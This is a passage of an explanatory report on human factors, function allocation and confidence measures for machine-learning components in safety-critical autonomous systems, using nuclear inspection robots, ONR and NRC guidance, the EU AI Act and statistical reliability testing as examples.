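# Human factors and confidence measures for machine-learning components in safety-critical autonomous systems

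## What human factors and confidence measures are, and why learned components need both

Human factors, which some industries call ergonomics or human engineering, is the branch of engineering that studies how people perform in technical systems and fits equipment, tasks and organisations to what people can reliably do. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, defines it in its inspectors' guide *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023) as the study of the environmental, organisational, job and individual factors that influence performance. If an operator presses the wrong button, investigators following this definition would examine the button, the shift pattern and the training record. Campaigns to make staff more careful are only one part of the work.

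Confidence measures come from machine learning. A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises obstacles in camera images, is a system part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. A confidence measure is a number that software computes with each of the component's outputs, meant to show how likely that output is to be right.

A person who has to step in when a learned component fails needs some sign of the failure early enough to act. A confidence measure can provide that sign. The person must also be free, informed and trained enough to respond to it. These are human factors concerns, and improving the confidence measure does not resolve them.

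### One robot in a corridor

As an inspection robot drives along a corridor in a disused nuclear plant, its neural network might classify a camera image as "path clear" with a confidence of 0.97. If that confidence is reliable, about 97 of every 100 outputs with the same score will be correct. Engineers call this agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct outputs calibration.

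A monitor is software or hardware that watches the learned component at run time and reacts to a suspected failure. The simplest kind rejects any verdict whose confidence is below a threshold. A monitor can err by accepting a wrong verdict (a missed failure) or rejecting a correct one (a false alarm).

When the monitor rejects a verdict, the robot enters a safe state, in which it can wait without causing harm, and sends a request to a supervisor. In this report, a supervisor is a person, on site or remote, who oversees the machines and answers their requests, though some papers use the word for the monitor. Standing still is a safe state for a slow robot in an empty corridor but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, so the same monitor can be useful in one machine and dangerous in the other.

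The operating domain is the set of conditions engineers designed and tested the system for, such as dry floors and working lights, so a flooded corridor is outside the robot's domain. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data engineers trained the component on. The two ideas overlap, but an input can be out-of-distribution even within the operating domain. For example, a corridor hung with yellow plastic sheeting may meet the domain's definition but look unlike anything in the training images.

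### How learned components fail

Much ordinary software fails visibly. The program crashes, a reading falls outside its permitted range, or a timer expires before an answer arrives. Ordinary software can also produce wrong output without any visible sign, but engineers can check that output against a specification and usually trace the error to a line somebody wrote.

Neither is available for a learned component. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, explains why in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for ONR. Nobody can specify the correct answer for every possible image in advance, and machine learning would probably be unnecessary if somebody could. The training data therefore serves as the specification. As a result, a network that mistakes a reflection on a wet floor for open space performs the same arithmetic as when it is right,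 without crashing or producing a fault signal.

Learned components are also harder to test and repair. The output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so two passed tests give little evidence about the inputs between them. Retraining to remove one error changes the component's behaviour on every other input, including those it previously handled correctly. Adelard concludes that although the failures of a fixed component are systematic in principle (the same image gives the same mistake), treating them as random is more practical.

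That concession lets an engineer speak of a failure rate for a neural network much as a human factors specialist speaks of a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person gets a task wrong on each attempt. It also obscures the fact that a network's errors, unlike random ones, tend to cluster wherever the conditions that provoke them persist.

The worst failures are those that look like correct outputs. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, classes a failure as detectable if a conventional monitor or an attentive person would notice it immediately or soon after. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong outputs, which would probably go unnoticed until they began to harm other plant systems. In the report's risk table, undetectability alone raises a system's risk level from low to medium where failure would have a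 minor impact on safety functions, and from medium to high where the impact would be significant.

Adelard's examples of confidently wrong output come from language models, but an obstacle detector can have the same problem. A typical image classifier divides a total score of 1 among the classes it was trained to recognise. When an image is unlike anything in the training data, one class still scores highest, and nothing in the calculation guarantees that its score will be low. The confidence measure may be least reliable on the inputs for which a supervisor most needs it. How often this happens has to be measured for each component.

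Adelard is sceptical that having a person watch the system can replace a confidence measure. Its example is the safety driver of a self-driving car, who has to recognise that the car is driving unsafely and intervene in time to stop it or avoid a collision. A person who can do only one of these adds no protection. Organisations may still keep such a person in place as what Adelard calls a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they could not see.

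Relying on the monitor alone is no better, because someone must respond to each flag. The *Route Map* warns that frequent false alarms can strain operators and raise the risk elsewhere in the plant, even if the system producing them has no safety role.

### The nuclear principles and their two readings

The practice of treating these problems together can be traced to British nuclear regulation. ONR's inspectors judge a site's safety case against a set of Safety Assessment Principles, twelve of which (EHF.1 to EHF.12) concern human factors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the principles describe what ONR would normally expect to see rather than what the law requires, and a site operator may argue for another way to reach the same level of safety.

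The concerns in this group that bear most directly on learned components are monitoring, competence, staffing and reliability analysis. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps twelve human factors principles but rewords several and reorders the last few, so their numbers may differ between editions. Colin Tait, a deputy director at ONR, described the whole revision in the regulator's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) as one of the most significant updates to its safety framework in recent years.

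| Concern | What ONR expects where people do the work | Number in 2021 | Number in the 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | People can see the state of the plant, and those who may have to take over from automation have time and information to follow events | EHF.7 (interfaces) | EHF.2 (guidance), EHF.7 |
| Competence | Only people with demonstrated ability carry out actions that affect safety | EHF.8 | EHF.8 |
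| Staffing | There are enough competent people in every operating state, with an achievable workload | EHF.11 | EHF.10 |
| Reliability analysis | Analysts identify the human actions on which safety depends and justify how reliable they take them to be | EHF.10 | EHF.12 |

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard produced for ONR, examines whether the existing principles are adequate for machine learning. It gives two separate readings of the human factors principles.

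On the first reading, the principles still apply to the operators, maintainers and bystanders who work with or near machines that contain learned components. Adelard found the principles largely intact but the methods that support them in doubt. An operator may trust the machine too much and overlook its errors, or trust it too little and keep intervening. Either habit changes how often the operator errs, and analysts have little experience data for estimating the change. Maintenance staff can cause harm in new ways, for instance by recalibrating a sensor that feeds a neural network. Everyone who shares space with the machine needs training. The only principle that looked open to challenge was EHF.2, on dividing safety actions between people and equipment, because it may rest on an unstated assumption that equipment is more trustworthy than people. Adelard also recalled the "ironies of automation",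 the old observation that operators lose the skills they need for the rare cases the automation leaves to them.

In the second, odder reading, Adelard supposed that machine learning had replaced the human operator completely, and applied the same principles to the machine as to a member of staff. These cover whether the machine is competent, whether there are enough machines, and whether each is fit for duty. The report's naïve version of fatigue is a flat battery. A more serious counterpart is overload, in which a robot with too many tasks loses track of its surroundings. Human factors and confidence measures meet in reliability analysis, where Adelard remarked that one would have to understand the component's failures and their likelihood, and that this might require an understanding of confidence measures and monitoring of performance.

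There is a good argument for the exercise, although Adelard called it speculative and conceded that principles written for engineering might serve better in a real analysis. Employers cannot inspect an operator's reasoning, so they examine and supervise people, roster enough of them and estimate how often they make errors. Much of this practice is relevant to neural networks because they are also opaque. Adelard compared the two as well, noting that the performance of such systems will be uncertain, just as people's is.

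The analogy with human staff fails in at least two ways. First, human inspectors have different weaknesses, but robots running the same network share theirs, so an image that defeats one will defeat them all. ONR makes the general point in its draft principles that duplicate equipment protects against independent failures but not against a design or software error common to every copy. Second, an examiner who sees a trainee recognise fifty obstacles can reasonably expect the trainee to recognise the next one, but the same test gives no such basis for expecting it of a network. Adelard warned in 2026 that people readily credit these systems with an understanding they have not shown. The analogy is still useful for suggesting questions about a component, but the answers have to come from engineering evidence about that component.

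### Robots in hazardous environments

Adelard finished its report on 2 June 2021. On 14 June, Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN), a British research hub, issued *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper for developers of robots that work in radioactive and other hazardous places. The white paper focuses on the machine. It defines an autonomous system as one that makes decisions free from human intervention, unlike a thermostat, which only reacts. Its household example is a vacuum cleaner that could decide not to clean because somebody in the house is asleep.

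Several of the white paper's seven recommendations concern components that engineers cannot fully analyse. A more analysable "governor" should check a learned classifier's output before it reaches motors or other actuators. A monitor should be simpler than the component it watches, and it may be wise to run it on separate hardware so that one electrical fault cannot disable both. Developers should also define each task in detail, including its expected inputs and outputs and its possible failures, because verification requires such a definition. The white paper also gives priority to automating work that harms people, and calls for consulting them during design.

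The demand for simplicity is hard to reconcile with confidence measures. A monitor that compares a number with a threshold is very simple software, but if the neural network produces that number, the monitor relies on the same opaque computation it was supposed to guard against.

Most of this also applies outside nuclear sites. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) presented the white paper as their own in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* and described their collaboration with ONR. They argued that sectors face different hazards but share the difficulties of autonomous software. Adelard expected road transport and defence to adopt the technology before the nuclear industry, and advised ONR to use those sectors' work.

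### Ten robots and one shift

Suppose ten inspection robots patrol the disused plant. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

- Between them, the ten robots issue 10,000 "path clear" verdicts in an eight-hour shift.
- Of these verdicts, 1 percent are wrong: something is in the way.
- The monitor flags 90 percent of the wrong verdicts.
- It also flags 5 percent of the right ones.
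- A robot whose verdict the monitor flags stops and sends a request to a supervisor, who needs one minute to deal with it.

If the monitor raises no flag, the robot drives on. In the minute allowed, the supervisor opens the request, looks at the picture, decides and replies. The example leaves out the opposite mistake, a "path blocked" verdict in front of an empty corridor, which delays the robot but leaves it standing safely. All the percentages are averages over the shift, but in a real plant one failed lamp could spoil every verdict in a corridor for an hour and leave the rest of the day almost free of errors. The number of supervisors on duty and their error rate are not yet fixed.

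## Dividing the work between people and the learned component

Someone has to decide what the supervisors will do before working out how many the ten robots need. Human factors specialists use the term "allocation of function" for deciding which tasks people do, which machines do and which they share. Designers can easily make this decision by default, automating whatever the technology can handle and leaving the rest to people, but nuclear regulators expect a documented argument for the allocation.

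### From a list of tasks to an assignment

*Function allocation myths, process and emerging methods*, a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work.

NUREG-0711, the guide that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review the human factors work of reactor applicants, describes how to divide tasks between people and machines. With small changes, the procedure also fits a machine that contains a learned component.

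1. List the safety tasks. The analyst starts from a broad function, such as keeping the robot from hitting anything, and breaks it down until each part is a single human action or piece of equipment. The analyst also notes what would show that the function is needed, that it is working and that it can stop.
2. Analyse what each task demands. This step, task analysis, begins with a plain narrative of what someone has to do. It then covers what they must perceive, the decision they must make, the action that follows, the time available and whatever else they are doing at that moment.
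3. Assign each task to people, to equipment or to both, and record the reason.
4. State what happens when the assigned party fails: who or what notices, what takes over and how long that takes.

NRC applies detailed task analysis to work that designers have already assigned to people. The machine's tasks are worth analysing too, and Adelard suggested in 2021 that task analysis might help to model how an automated system will behave. The analysis of people's work has to include the tasks that automation creates, such as monitoring the system, noticing that it has degraded and providing backup.

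For the third step, NRC gives reasons for assigning a function to automation or to people. Automation suits actions that must be very fast, very precise or repeated many times. If a pump trips and the plant needs a response within seconds, for example, operators will probably not recognise the trip in time. People should keep functions that need knowledge and judgement. They should sometimes also keep a function that a machine could perform, so that they stay alert and know the state of the plant.

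Obstacle recognition meets both descriptions. The robots have to do it 10,000 times a shift, which rules out people, but telling a shadow from a fallen cable tray may take knowledge of the plant. The practical answer is to divide the task by case, using the confidence threshold to determine which verdicts go to a supervisor. Human factors researchers use the term "dynamic function allocation" for assignments that change during operation. Adjusting the threshold changes the supervisor's job, so an engineer who adjusts it ought to repeat the task analysis.

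### Five levels of automation

NUREG-0711 has five levels between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Who does what | The inspection robot at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | A person performs the whole task | A supervisor drives the robot by joystick, using its video |
| Shared operation | Automation performs some parts and a person the others | The network marks obstacles on the video and the supervisor drives |
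| Operation by consent | Automation acts once a person has approved | The robot plans a way round an obstacle and waits for approval |
| Operation by exception | Automation acts alone except in situations defined in advance | The robot drives alone and waits for a supervisor when the monitor flags a verdict |
| Autonomous operation | Automation acts and people have no part in the task | The robot drives alone and resolves flagged verdicts itself |

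The fourth level, operation by exception, is ambiguous. ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), which repeats the scale for British inspectors, describes it both as requiring a person to approve critical actions before they start and as letting the system start most actions unless the operator intervenes. A robot whose supervisor is busy with another robot and does not reply would stay where it is under the first description but drive on under the second. A safety case that claims "operation by exception" must therefore specify which description it means.

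An older scale avoids the ambiguity. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published its ten levels in 2000, and Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020) reproduce them in *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*. At level 5 the machine acts if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the machine acts and then reports what it did. The scheme also splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), and designers can set a different level for each. The inspection robot gathers and analyses pictures almost entirely by itself, but its deciding stage drops to level 5 whenever the monitor raises a flag. A single label for the whole robot would hide the fact that a person has influence only at the deciding stage.

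### Whether people or machines should have the benefit of the doubt

British nuclear regulation favours higher levels of automation. Under its principle EHF.2, ONR asks designers to minimise dependence on human action for keeping or regaining a stable, safe state, and to justify how they divide safety actions between people and engineered systems. This is reasonable for conventional equipment such as a pressure switch, which engineers can test against a specification and which does not get tired or distracted.

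Adelard suspected that EHF.2 rests on a hidden assumption that equipment is more trustworthy than people. For a learned component, this assumption has to be shown to hold. If it is false, a designer who follows the first half of EHF.2 moves the task to the less reliable of the two. Adelard set out three possible allocations.

| Option | Fit with EHF.2 | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
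| Automation alone | Good | Evidence shows that the learned component is dependable enough for the task | Nobody is there to catch a wrong output |
| Automation with a person as backup | Doubtful | The operator of the site wants to gain confidence in the component | If incidents are rare, the backup provides little information |
| A person keeps the task | Poor | The person is more reliable, or nobody can show that the component is at least as good | The person's own errors, and the labour |

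In the invented robot example, manually checking every "path clear" verdict at one minute each would take 10,000 minutes per shift, enough to occupy 21 people without a break. With automation alone and no monitor, the robots would act on all 100 wrong verdicts. With a monitor and a supervisor as backup, all but ten of these would reach a person.

Those ten matter for the argument about the middle option because the supervisor is a backup only for failures that the monitor flags. A safety case that counts the supervisor as a backup for all 100 failures overstates the protection.

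Adelard recommended clarifying EHF.2 or its guidance to address the balance between minimal reliance on people and appropriate reliance on machine learning. The second half of the principle already requires the division of work to be justified, which gives an inspector grounds to reject an allocation that rests on the hidden assumption. Adelard also proposed that any figure the old safety case assumed for human performance could become a benchmark for the learned component to beat.

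### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* makes the classic argument against the middle option. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must also watch a process in which almost nothing happens, which people do badly, and take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the plant, and operators lose both when the automation normally runs the plant. Better automation makes interventions rarer, so operators are less prepared for each one. Johnsen and Park (2025) state in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that operators therefore need more training as automation increases, for interventions that seldom happen.

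Later work on automation has mostly reached the same conclusion. Fleming and colleagues cite the "automation conundrum" that Mica Endsley described in 2016, in which operators become less aware of what a system is doing, and less likely to be able to take control, as it becomes more autonomous and more reliable. ONR, citing experience from aviation, warns inspectors that using a person as the failsafe is difficult. Johnsen and Park, who drew on accident reports, interviews and workshops in several industries, observed that people in a crisis can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. This figure comes from cases and should not be used in calculations as a measured average, but it casts doubt on any design that gives the human backup only a few seconds.

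Aviation also provides the best evidence against the broader reading of Bainbridge that automation makes the whole system less safe. Airliners are highly automated, yet Johnsen and Park report that airlines in the International Air Transport Association, which account for 82 percent of air traffic, had no hull losses in 2012 or in 2017. They link this record to human factors work since the Second World War and to a culture of open reporting. Bainbridge's ironies concern what happens when automation fails, and an industry can apparently, at considerable expense, keep such failures rare and prepare for them.

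How well Bainbridge's argument applies to learned components depends on the supervisor's job. It is stronger in one respect, because a network can fail without setting off any alarm. But a supervisor who answers requests all day is hardly bored and gets constant practice at judging pictures. The warning does apply to driving a robot out of a corridor by hand, which that supervisor does not practise.

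### What the British regulator expects of the person's role

In May 2025, ONR added an expanded Appendix B on automated and autonomous assistive systems to its interface guide. The appendix covers robots and vehicles that follow a route with little human action, as long as a person remains in command. It is guidance for inspectors rather than law, and its first question is whether a site should use such a system at all, even if it could.

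Where an assistive system might affect nuclear safety, a person should start or confirm each action it recommends. ONR specifically rejects the alternative in which the action starts automatically unless somebody vetoes it in time. This excludes level 6 of the older scale, and with it the second meaning of operation by exception.

ONR also says that nobody should have to respond rapidly when the system fails, because people need time to work out what is going on. This extends ONR's existing principle ESS.8, under which, as Adelard summarises it, fast-acting faults should need no human intervention for 30 minutes. Adelard wondered whether that assumption would still be reasonable for a system with machine learning.

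ONR expects the person's role to be more than patching incomplete automation, and ideally the work should become richer and more engaging. This is the hardest of its expectations to inspect. ONR also expects a site to substantiate the claim that a system reduces workload before giving the operators other duties, since those duties may become their main focus. This is easier to check. Under the guide, a person who has taken over control also needs to know when it is safe to hand the task back and what the system will do next, including whether it will trip for lack of valid data.

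A designer can largely reconcile confirming every action with EHF.2, which asks for as little dependence on people as possible, by separating entering a safe state from leaving it. The robot can stop without help, which satisfies EHF.2, and wait for a person's consent before it moves again, which satisfies Appendix B. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* similarly allows reactor operators to start a safety function but requires that they be unable to negate a correct safety system action. This rule is difficult to apply to a learned component because, when a supervisor releases a stopped robot, neither the supervisor's judgement nor the robot's output establishes for certain whether the stop was correct.

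A robotaxi drives itself but asks a remote person for advice when it cannot interpret a scene, for example when it cannot tell whether a row of cones closes the lane. It uses the answer in its own planning and keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 14 metres every second, so no remote person could confirm each movement. This arrangement meets ONR's expectation that nobody has to respond rapidly, but not its expectation that a person confirms every safety-relevant action. The learned components therefore have to handle the situation until an answer arrives, and cope if the answer is wrong or never comes. ONR's expectations suit a slow robot in an empty corridor much better, because it can wait for a person to respond.

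### Legal duties of oversight

In the European Union, the AI Act turns some of these expectations into law for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly about design. Providers must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risk, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

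- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

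Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Besides changing a date, the amendment moves machinery, including robots, to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include the design requirements, and therefore Article 14, but not Article 26. A company that makes an inspection robot for the European market will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but its customer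 will not have to appoint competent people to oversee it unless other law requires this. Road vehicles were already in Section B, so the two articles do not apply directly to robotaxis either.

Johnsen and Park think the goal should be "meaningful human control" rather than oversight. People have used the phrase since about 2010, first in the debate over autonomous weapons and later about self-driving cars. Johnsen and Park define it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, subject to human abilities and limitations. In their view, the AI Act concentrates on letting a person monitor and intervene, but control also depends on workload, alarms, procedures and learning from accidents.

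The contrast is somewhat overstated, since Article 26 does cover training, authority and support. The final clause of their definition is the useful part, because an assessor can test a design against it by comparing the time each task allows with the time people need. A machine that gives its supervisor five seconds to prevent a collision fails the definition, even if it has an excellent stop button, because people cannot reliably act that fast.

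### Assigning the work of the ten robots

Applied to the disused plant, the four steps might produce the following allocation.

| Safety task | What it demands | Assigned to | If that party fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise obstacles | An answer within a fraction of a second, 10,000 times a shift | Learned component | The monitor flags doubtful verdicts, and a contact bumper stops the robot if a wrong one gets through |
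| Stop the robot | Action within the braking distance | Conventional control software | Brakes engage when power or the signal is lost |
| Judge a flagged picture | Knowledge of the plant and about a minute of attention | Supervisor | The robot stays where it is until someone answers |
| Release the robot | A decision without time pressure | Supervisor, by consent | The robot restarts at a crawl, so that a wrong release ends in a light touch |
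| Notice a pattern, such as a dark corridor | Memory across robots and hours | Shared: software counts flags by place, and the supervisor decides whether to close the corridor | Software closes the corridor when the count passes a fixed limit |
| Recover a stuck robot | Manual driving, perhaps for half an hour | A second trained person | The robot waits, and others avoid the corridor |

The monitor misses ten wrong verdicts, and no supervisor hears about them. The table includes the bumper because protection in these cases has to come from equipment that does not depend on the camera or the network. If a light touch could cause harm, for instance by disturbing contaminated dust, a bumper would not be enough and the robot would need a separate range sensor or a different route.

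The recovery task goes to someone other than the supervisor, even though the supervisor already knows the robots. NRC asks designers to check a person's combined duties as well as each one separately, and giving the supervisor both jobs fails that check. During half an hour at the joystick, the supervisor could not respond to the other nine robots, which would stop one after another as their monitors raised flags. The robots would be safe, but the inspection would halt, and whoever was in charge would be tempted to lower the threshold to restart it.

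## Showing that the learned component is competent for its task

In the disused plant, a neural network recognised obstacles. If a person had done that job, inspectors would ask for a training record, an assessment and perhaps a period of supervised work. Somebody has to create equivalent evidence of competence for the network.

### The component as a member of staff

Adelard's 2021 report for ONR has a table that applies the staff analogy to each principle in turn. Only the rows that lead to practical checks are shown below. They use the 2021 numbering, and the examples in the last column are invented.

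| Principle | For a person | For the learned component | In the disused plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHF.5, task analysis | Analysts work out what the task demands in perception, decision and action | The same demands become requirements for developers to verify | Recognise a fallen cable tray within a fraction of a second |
| EHF.6, workspaces | The workplace suits the people in it | Signs, rails and barriers that a machine can detect easily | Reflective tape along the corridor walls |
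| EHF.8, competence | Staff demonstrate their ability | Verification evidence, and checks that performance is still current | A test on pictures from the plant, repeated at intervals |
| EHF.9, procedures | Written procedures support reliable work | Monitors that assist or police the machine | A threshold on the confidence measure |
| EHF.10, reliability analysis | Analysts estimate how often people err | Knowledge of how the component fails and how often, with help from confidence measures and monitoring | A count of wrong verdicts by lighting and floor condition |
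| EHF.11, staffing | Enough competent people are available | Enough machines, including redundant ones | A spare robot, or a second detector |
| EHF.12, fitness for duty | Managers check that staff are fit to work | A check that the component is fit for a new task | A fresh test before the robots move to another building |

The EHF.6 row is easy to overlook. Taping the walls makes the task easier, and it may cost less than improving the network.

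Fitness for duty is the concept that changes most when applied to a network. For a person it concerns health, tiredness and alcohol, but a network stays fit unless its task or surroundings change. British regulators tried out two proposed uses of AI with the nuclear industry in 2023. According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, one recommendation was to assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate whenever a system moves to a new operation or phase. A site that follows this advice has to prove the data suitable again, even if the new building looks much like the old one.

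ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) says that extra protective measures may be appropriate during a machine's commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks. This resembles the probation period that new staff often serve. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* gives recent support to the wider analogy between staff and machines, reporting that project participants saw the industry's knowledge of human decision-making as a basis for setting expectations of AI.

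The analogy fails in the competence row because a network's success in a test does not carry over to new cases as a person's does. In Adelard's example, a network trained to find anomalies in X-ray images might instead learn to recognise the hospital name printed on them, if most of the positive cases came from one hospital. Few examiners would suspect a student radiologist of relying on the hospital name, but a network that did so could pass every test made from the same collection and fail elsewhere.

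Software testers often concentrate on boundary values and assume that behaviour between them is predictable. Adelard rejects this approach for learned components because the boundaries may be impossible to identify and defects have appeared far from any expected edge case.

In other respects, the analogy with staff understates how thoroughly a network can be tested. A network can be tested on 30,000 pictures, far more than anyone could test a person on, and the result applies to every robot that runs the same software on equivalent hardware. Adelard suggests that engineering principles might work better, and for competence this seems right, because the staff principles don't indicate how many pictures are enough.

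### Defining the operating domain and testing within it

A test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so the first step is to write down the operating domain. RAIN's white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*, recommends a mission definition that lists the robot's tasks and the hazards of the place where it will work. It also recommends combining mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests. Proof is precise but may require a simplified model of the system, while physical tests are realistic but can't cover every case. Simulation falls between the two. The robot's stopping logic is easier to prove correct than its neural network, so evidence about the network comes mostly from simulation and physical tests.

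Assessors can then divide the domain into slices. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a car in a city by day, on a dry road, at a junction with traffic lights, travelling at 10 to 15 metres per second with version 5.2 of its software. The same junction in a different speed range is another slice. The version number belongs in the description because retraining, in effect, produces a new component.

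Performance depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on the limits of the domain, so Adelard wants the definition of the operating environment to include the distribution of inputs. Suppose the inspection robots' network is wrong on 0.6 percent of "path clear" verdicts over dry floors and 8.6 percent over wet ones. If 5 percent of verdicts concern wet floors, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 8.6, or 1 percent. If a leaking roof raises the wet share to 20 percent, the same network under the same list of permitted conditions has an error rate of 2.2 percent, and the ten robots produce 220 wrong verdicts a shift instead of 100.

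The same arithmetic helps with rare conditions. Testers can collect far more wet-floor pictures than the plant would normally supply, measure the error rate for each condition, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in the plant. If they pool the pictures without weighting them, wet floors will count for too much in the overall error rate.

Developers often split one collection of pictures into a training set and a test set. Adelard accepts results on such a test set as evidence that the network fits the data, but not that it will work as intended in use. If a survey team took all the pictures with the lights on, neither set includes dark corridors, and the test cannot reveal the gap. Testing on a separate set of pictures from the plant gives better evidence, although real data is often scarce, particularly for faults and accidents.

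Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each test without relying on the network's own score. When the network reports "path clear", the robot drives on, and the bumper will usually detect any obstacle the network missed. A "path blocked" output is harder to check, because the robot stops and there is no collision whether or not the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors of automated cars handle this problem by using data recorded before an intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, so the answer depends partly on the model they use.

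### How much a run of correct verdicts proves

Suppose a component gives a wrong output on a fraction *p* of inputs, and testers draw *n* inputs at random from the operating domain. The chance of getting all *n* right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this is 5 percent or less, a test without failures would be a surprising result for so unreliable a component. The testers can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

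*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. The last column below assumes that a person needs one minute to establish the right answer for each picture.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Checking time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 50 hours |
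| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 500 hours |

The 95 percent confidence level means that at most one in 20 components whose failure rate is at or above the claimed rate would pass the test. It does not mean that a component that has passed has a 95 percent chance of having a failure rate below the claimed one.

Correct verdicts on two pictures are little evidence about the pictures between them. Random sampling avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about those pictures, but it supports a claim only about average performance over the domain. A network could pass the 3,000-picture test and still be wrong on every picture of yellow plastic sheeting, if such pictures were rare.

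The inspection robots' network is wrong 1 percent of the time, so it has practically no chance of giving 3,000 correct verdicts in a row. Testers should instead count the errors a component like this makes. If they find 100 in 10,000 independent trials, the true error rate probably lies between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Failure-free testing is more suitable for a much better detector, or for the complete robot with its monitor and bumper.

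The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is hard to achieve with cameras. A camera can take 30 pictures of the same fallen pipe in a second, but these amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. Salako and Muhammad count each decision as one trial, however many sensor readings go into it, and concede that even successive decisions are only approximately independent.

Figures that the 2021 report for ONR took from a survey of object-tracking software give evidence of how strong the dependence can be. The best tracker in the comparison missed about 24 percent of object appearances in individual video frames. If these misses had been independent, hardly any object would have stayed undetected for long. Yet the tracker lost about 22 percent of the objects for most of their time in view, which suggests that it kept missing the same ones. The software is now old, but the same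 check is still worth making on any new detector.

In the extreme case, all the verdicts from one pass down a corridor are right or wrong together. If the robots make 50 passes, their 10,000 verdicts count as only 50 trials. With no failures, 50 trials support a claimed failure rate of just under 6 percent, whereas 10,000 independent trials would support 0.03 percent.

Fatal crashes are so rare that, even with perfect independence, showing that a car has fewer than one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the accepted finding that road testing alone cannot demonstrate such low rates in a feasible distance. It proposes giving credit for what assessors know before the test begins.

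### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines earlier knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it after the test. However, nobody can justify a complete distribution. An assessor may have good reason to be 90 percent confident that a detector meets its target, but no reason to spread that 90 percent, or the other 10, in any particular way across the possible failure rates.

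In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that evidence supports, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The method then finds, among all priors consistent with those parts, the one that gives the worst result.

Suppose a developer offers the plant an improved detector, and the site wants to claim that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 verdicts. Call this bound *b*. Before testing, the assessor has confidence *a* that the failure rate is no higher than a stricter target, *t*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with these beliefs is

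*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *t*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The worst prior, the one least favorable to the detector, places the assessor's confidence exactly at *t*, the poorest performance that still meets the target, and the doubt just above *b*, where an unacceptable detector is most likely to pass. Under this prior, the number of trials needed for 95 percent confidence depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs.

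| Confidence before testing | Stricter target | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 830 |
| 50 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 3,270 |
| 90 percent | 1 in 1,000, the same as the claim | No number is enough |

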